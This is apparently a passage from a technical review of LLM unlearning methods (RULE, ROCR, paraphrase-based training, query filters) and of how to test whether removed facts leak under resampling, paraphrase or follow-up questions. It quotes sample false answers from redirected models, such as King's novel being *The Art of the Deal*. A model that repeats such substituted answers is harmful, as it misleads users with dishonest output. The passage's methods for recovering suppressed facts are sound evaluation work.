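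The result is excellent if the aim is to prevent disclosure, but RULE leaks far too little if the aim is to match the retrained model. The leakage score also can't distinguish a refusal from an invented answer, and the gradient-difference loss has no term that trains the model to refuse.

The result on MUSE is much weaker. MUSE's forget set consists of news articles, so Reisizadeh and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions about them for training and checked by hand that none overlapped with the test questions. They started from the BLUR-NPO model and sampled 50 answers per question. RULE leaked slightly more than BLUR-NPO with one sample and less with two or more, but its leakage score at 128 samples was still 0.68. Its retain-set score was 0.20, the lowest in the comparison, while the model before unlearning scored 0.32.

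Results may differ between the benchmarks because RULE mainly protects the questions it trains on. It varies the answers but not the wording of the questions, so it doesn't prepare the model for rewordings. But the two tests also differ in base model, loss and score, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. Testing the trained model on paraphrases of the TOFU test questions would check it directly.

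### Redirecting a concept

Ye and colleagues address changes of format with Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR). They reason that a question about Stephen King can take countless forms, but the model has to recognise King in all of them. ROCR therefore changes what the model recognises when it processes his name. If the name leads it to retrieve facts about Donald Trump, the wording of the question should matter much less.

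The method edits a single matrix $W$ in one of the model's feed-forward layers. First, Ye and colleagues run five sentences containing King's name through the model and average the layer's internal activations at the last token of the name. This gives a vector $k$ that acts as a key for King. They then average the model's hidden states for King and for Trump. The difference between the two, $R$, is the shift that would turn one into the other. The edit should add $R$ to the layer's output when $k$ appears, and otherwise change as little as possible. Their solution simplifies to

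$$\Delta W=\frac{R\,k^{\top}P}{1+k^{\top}P\,k}$$

The matrix $P$ removes the directions that the layer uses for other text. Ye and colleagues estimate these directions once per model from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. For any new activation $k'$, the edit adds $R$ times $k^{\top}Pk'/(1+k^{\top}Pk)$. Text whose activation resembles the key for King gets most of the shift, and unrelated text gets almost none. Because the edit needs no training, it took 21 seconds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO.

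The table gives the relative fall in the probability of correct answers on ORT, with the fall on the retain set in brackets.

| Model | Direct question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelled-out answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.47% (3.47%) | 59.62% (7.82%) | 24.50% (3.13%) | 28.72% (1.83%) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 58.99% (7.24%) | 44.89% (6.43%) | 18.67% (1.94%) | 22.21% (rise of 3.25%) |

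On Llama, ROCR lowers the probability of correct answers more than the other four methods do in every format, and it does much less damage to facts about other people. On Mistral, NPO does better than ROCR on fill-in-the-blank questions (55.17%), but it also lowers the retain-set probability in that format by almost a third.

ROCR still depends on the form of the query, though less than the older methods do. On multiple choice, where guessing limits the fall in accuracy to about 65%, ROCR achieved about 38% of the possible fall on Llama, compared with about 9% for refusal training. On spelled-out answers, the fall was only 28.72%, compared with 71.47% when the model could answer normally.

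The edit also depends on the person's name appearing in the question. A question about "the author of *Carrie*" never mentions King, so the activation that triggers the redirection might not appear until after the edited layer, once the model has worked out who the author is. ORT doesn't test such descriptions. Wang and colleagues' benchmark replaces a person's usual name with another one, so it would also be a useful test of ROCR.

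### Answers about someone else

ROCR's main weakness is that the model gives false answers in place of the true ones. When ROCR redirected Llama from King to Trump, the model answered that King's first published novel was *The Art of the Deal* and that his family had settled in Queens when he was 11. When the target was Tim Cook, it answered that "Stephen Cook" was the chief executive of Apple and had not published a novel. When the target was the video game *Minecraft*, it called King a physicist.

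Ye and colleagues value these replies because they sound natural and reveal nothing about King. But such substitutes are dishonest by Gu and colleagues' definition, no matter how consistently the model gives them, and King might well prefer that the model answer truthfully.

Redirecting to someone obscure would leave the model few facts to substitute, but when Ye and colleagues compared four people, redirection generally worked better the more famous the replacement was. Trump was the most effective, and the little-known Augustin Chaho was among the least. They suggest that a famous person's facts are better at overriding King's.

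Ye and colleagues also tried a version called ROCR-reject, which redirects the name to a vector optimised to make the model decline. This is closer to honest unlearning, and in some formats it suppressed the answer better than the standard method. However, it worked best on direct questions and its results varied more between formats, so it brings back some of the dependence on form that ROCR was meant to remove. Another version, which redirects to random noise, did slightly worse overall than either the standard method or ROCR-reject. These trials measured the probability of the correct answer, so they don't show how often the model refused or whether it would still refuse after a follow-up question.

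### Learning facts in several wordings

The remedies so far change a model that has already learned the facts. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines whether the original training text affects how well unlearning works later.

They fine-tuned three open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on facts about invented people. In one version of the training text, each fact appeared in a single wording, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father." In the other, it appeared in three, including "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry." They then removed some of the facts with gradient ascent or with task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model until it has overfitted the forget set, and subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters:

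$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}}=\theta_{\text{original}}-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfitted}}-\theta_{\text{original}})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the unlearning. Wu and colleagues tested whether forgetting carried over to new wordings by using paraphrases absent from both the original training and the unlearning. They report that the models that had learned several wordings did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons.

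That total overstates the benefit. Half of the comparisons use a measure on which a model also scores better if it knows more at the start, and the models trained on several wordings did better in every comparison in that half. Training on several wordings does improve that initial knowledge. On one dataset, it raised Llama-2-7B's average probability of the right answer to an unseen wording from 0.47 to 0.68.

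The other measure corrects for the different starting points. It is the area under the curve traced by the scores on both sets, each relative to its starting value, as unlearning gets stronger. An area of 0.5 means that the facts to forget and the facts to keep disappear at the same rate, and a larger area means more selective unlearning. Using several wordings raised the average area over the 24 combinations of model, dataset and method from 0.605 to 0.635, a fairly consistent but small gain.

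How the training text grouped facts also mattered. When Wu and colleagues trained the models on short biographies that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, the area averaged only about 0.52 on one of the two datasets, so unlearning was barely selective. Targeting all the facts about certain people raised it by 0.02 to 0.13. Writing each biography as separate one-fact sentences raised it by 0.09 to 0.14. The researchers recommend paraphrasing facts and separating those that someone may later want removed.

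These findings seem to conflict with Paul and colleagues' suggestion that it is harder to make a model forget a scientific claim in every wording when the claim appears in many texts, but the two studies vary different things. Wu and colleagues compared one wording with three and held the facts constant, while a widely cited claim may appear in hundreds of texts, mixed with related claims that the model should keep. Several wordings may help the model learn the fact as one thing that unlearning can target, while repetition and mixing with related claims make it harder to remove.

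The advice is also difficult to follow, because a developer can rewrite a company's fine-tuning data but not the whole web, and seldom knows in advance which facts people will ask to have removed. Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models, and did not test refusal training or feature randomisation. It is uncertain whether paraphrased training text would stabilise the answers of models unlearned with those two methods.

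### Filtering the question

A developer can also leave the model as it is and have a separate filter refuse forget-set questions. This helps against resampling if the filter always makes the same decision about the same prompt, because a question it blocks once will stay blocked after 64 attempts or 10,000, whatever the model's temperature.

When the filter misses a question, however, the unchanged model behind it gives the true answer, whereas an RMU model would guess. The critical test is therefore whether the filter catches paraphrases, translations and descriptions that avoid the person's name. The filter also has to read the whole conversation, because a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" doesn't mention Stephen King. It protects only a service that the developer controls, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

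A filter leaves the knowledge in the model, so it doesn't satisfy a promise to remove that knowledge. It could still be a sensible second layer for an unlearned model, where anything the filter missed would expose much less.

### How many paraphrases a test needs

Yu and colleagues compared Cascade with other methods using one generated paraphrase per question. A test like this can't measure how many facts a persistent user could recover.

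Suppose 5% of paraphrases leak in a test of 400 questions. It could be that 20 questions always leak and the rest never do, or that every question leaks in 5% of its wordings. A test with one paraphrase per question gives the same score in both cases. But a user who tried 20 wordings of each question would recover 5% of the answers in the first case and about 64% in the second, if the wordings leak independently.

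Testing even two paraphrases of each question helps show whether a model leaks on the same questions each time or on different ones. If the same 20 of 400 questions always leak, both paraphrases will leak for 5% of questions. If the leaks fall at random across the questions, both will leak for only 0.25%, or about one question. The tester therefore needs to report how often both paraphrases of a question leak, as well as the average leak rate.

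Ten paraphrases are too few to promise that an unlearned model won't reveal a particular fact. If the model is asked once and doesn't leak the fact, the 95% confidence upper bound on the share of possible wordings that do leak it is still 95%. Ten clean answers lower that upper bound to about 26%, and 59 lower it to just under 5%. These figures assume greedy decoding, so that each wording has one answer, and a random sample of the wordings that real users would choose. Paraphrases from one language model are more alike than such a sample, so 59 of them would be weaker evidence than the calculation implies. Questions from several sources would be stronger evidence than a larger number of paraphrases from one model.
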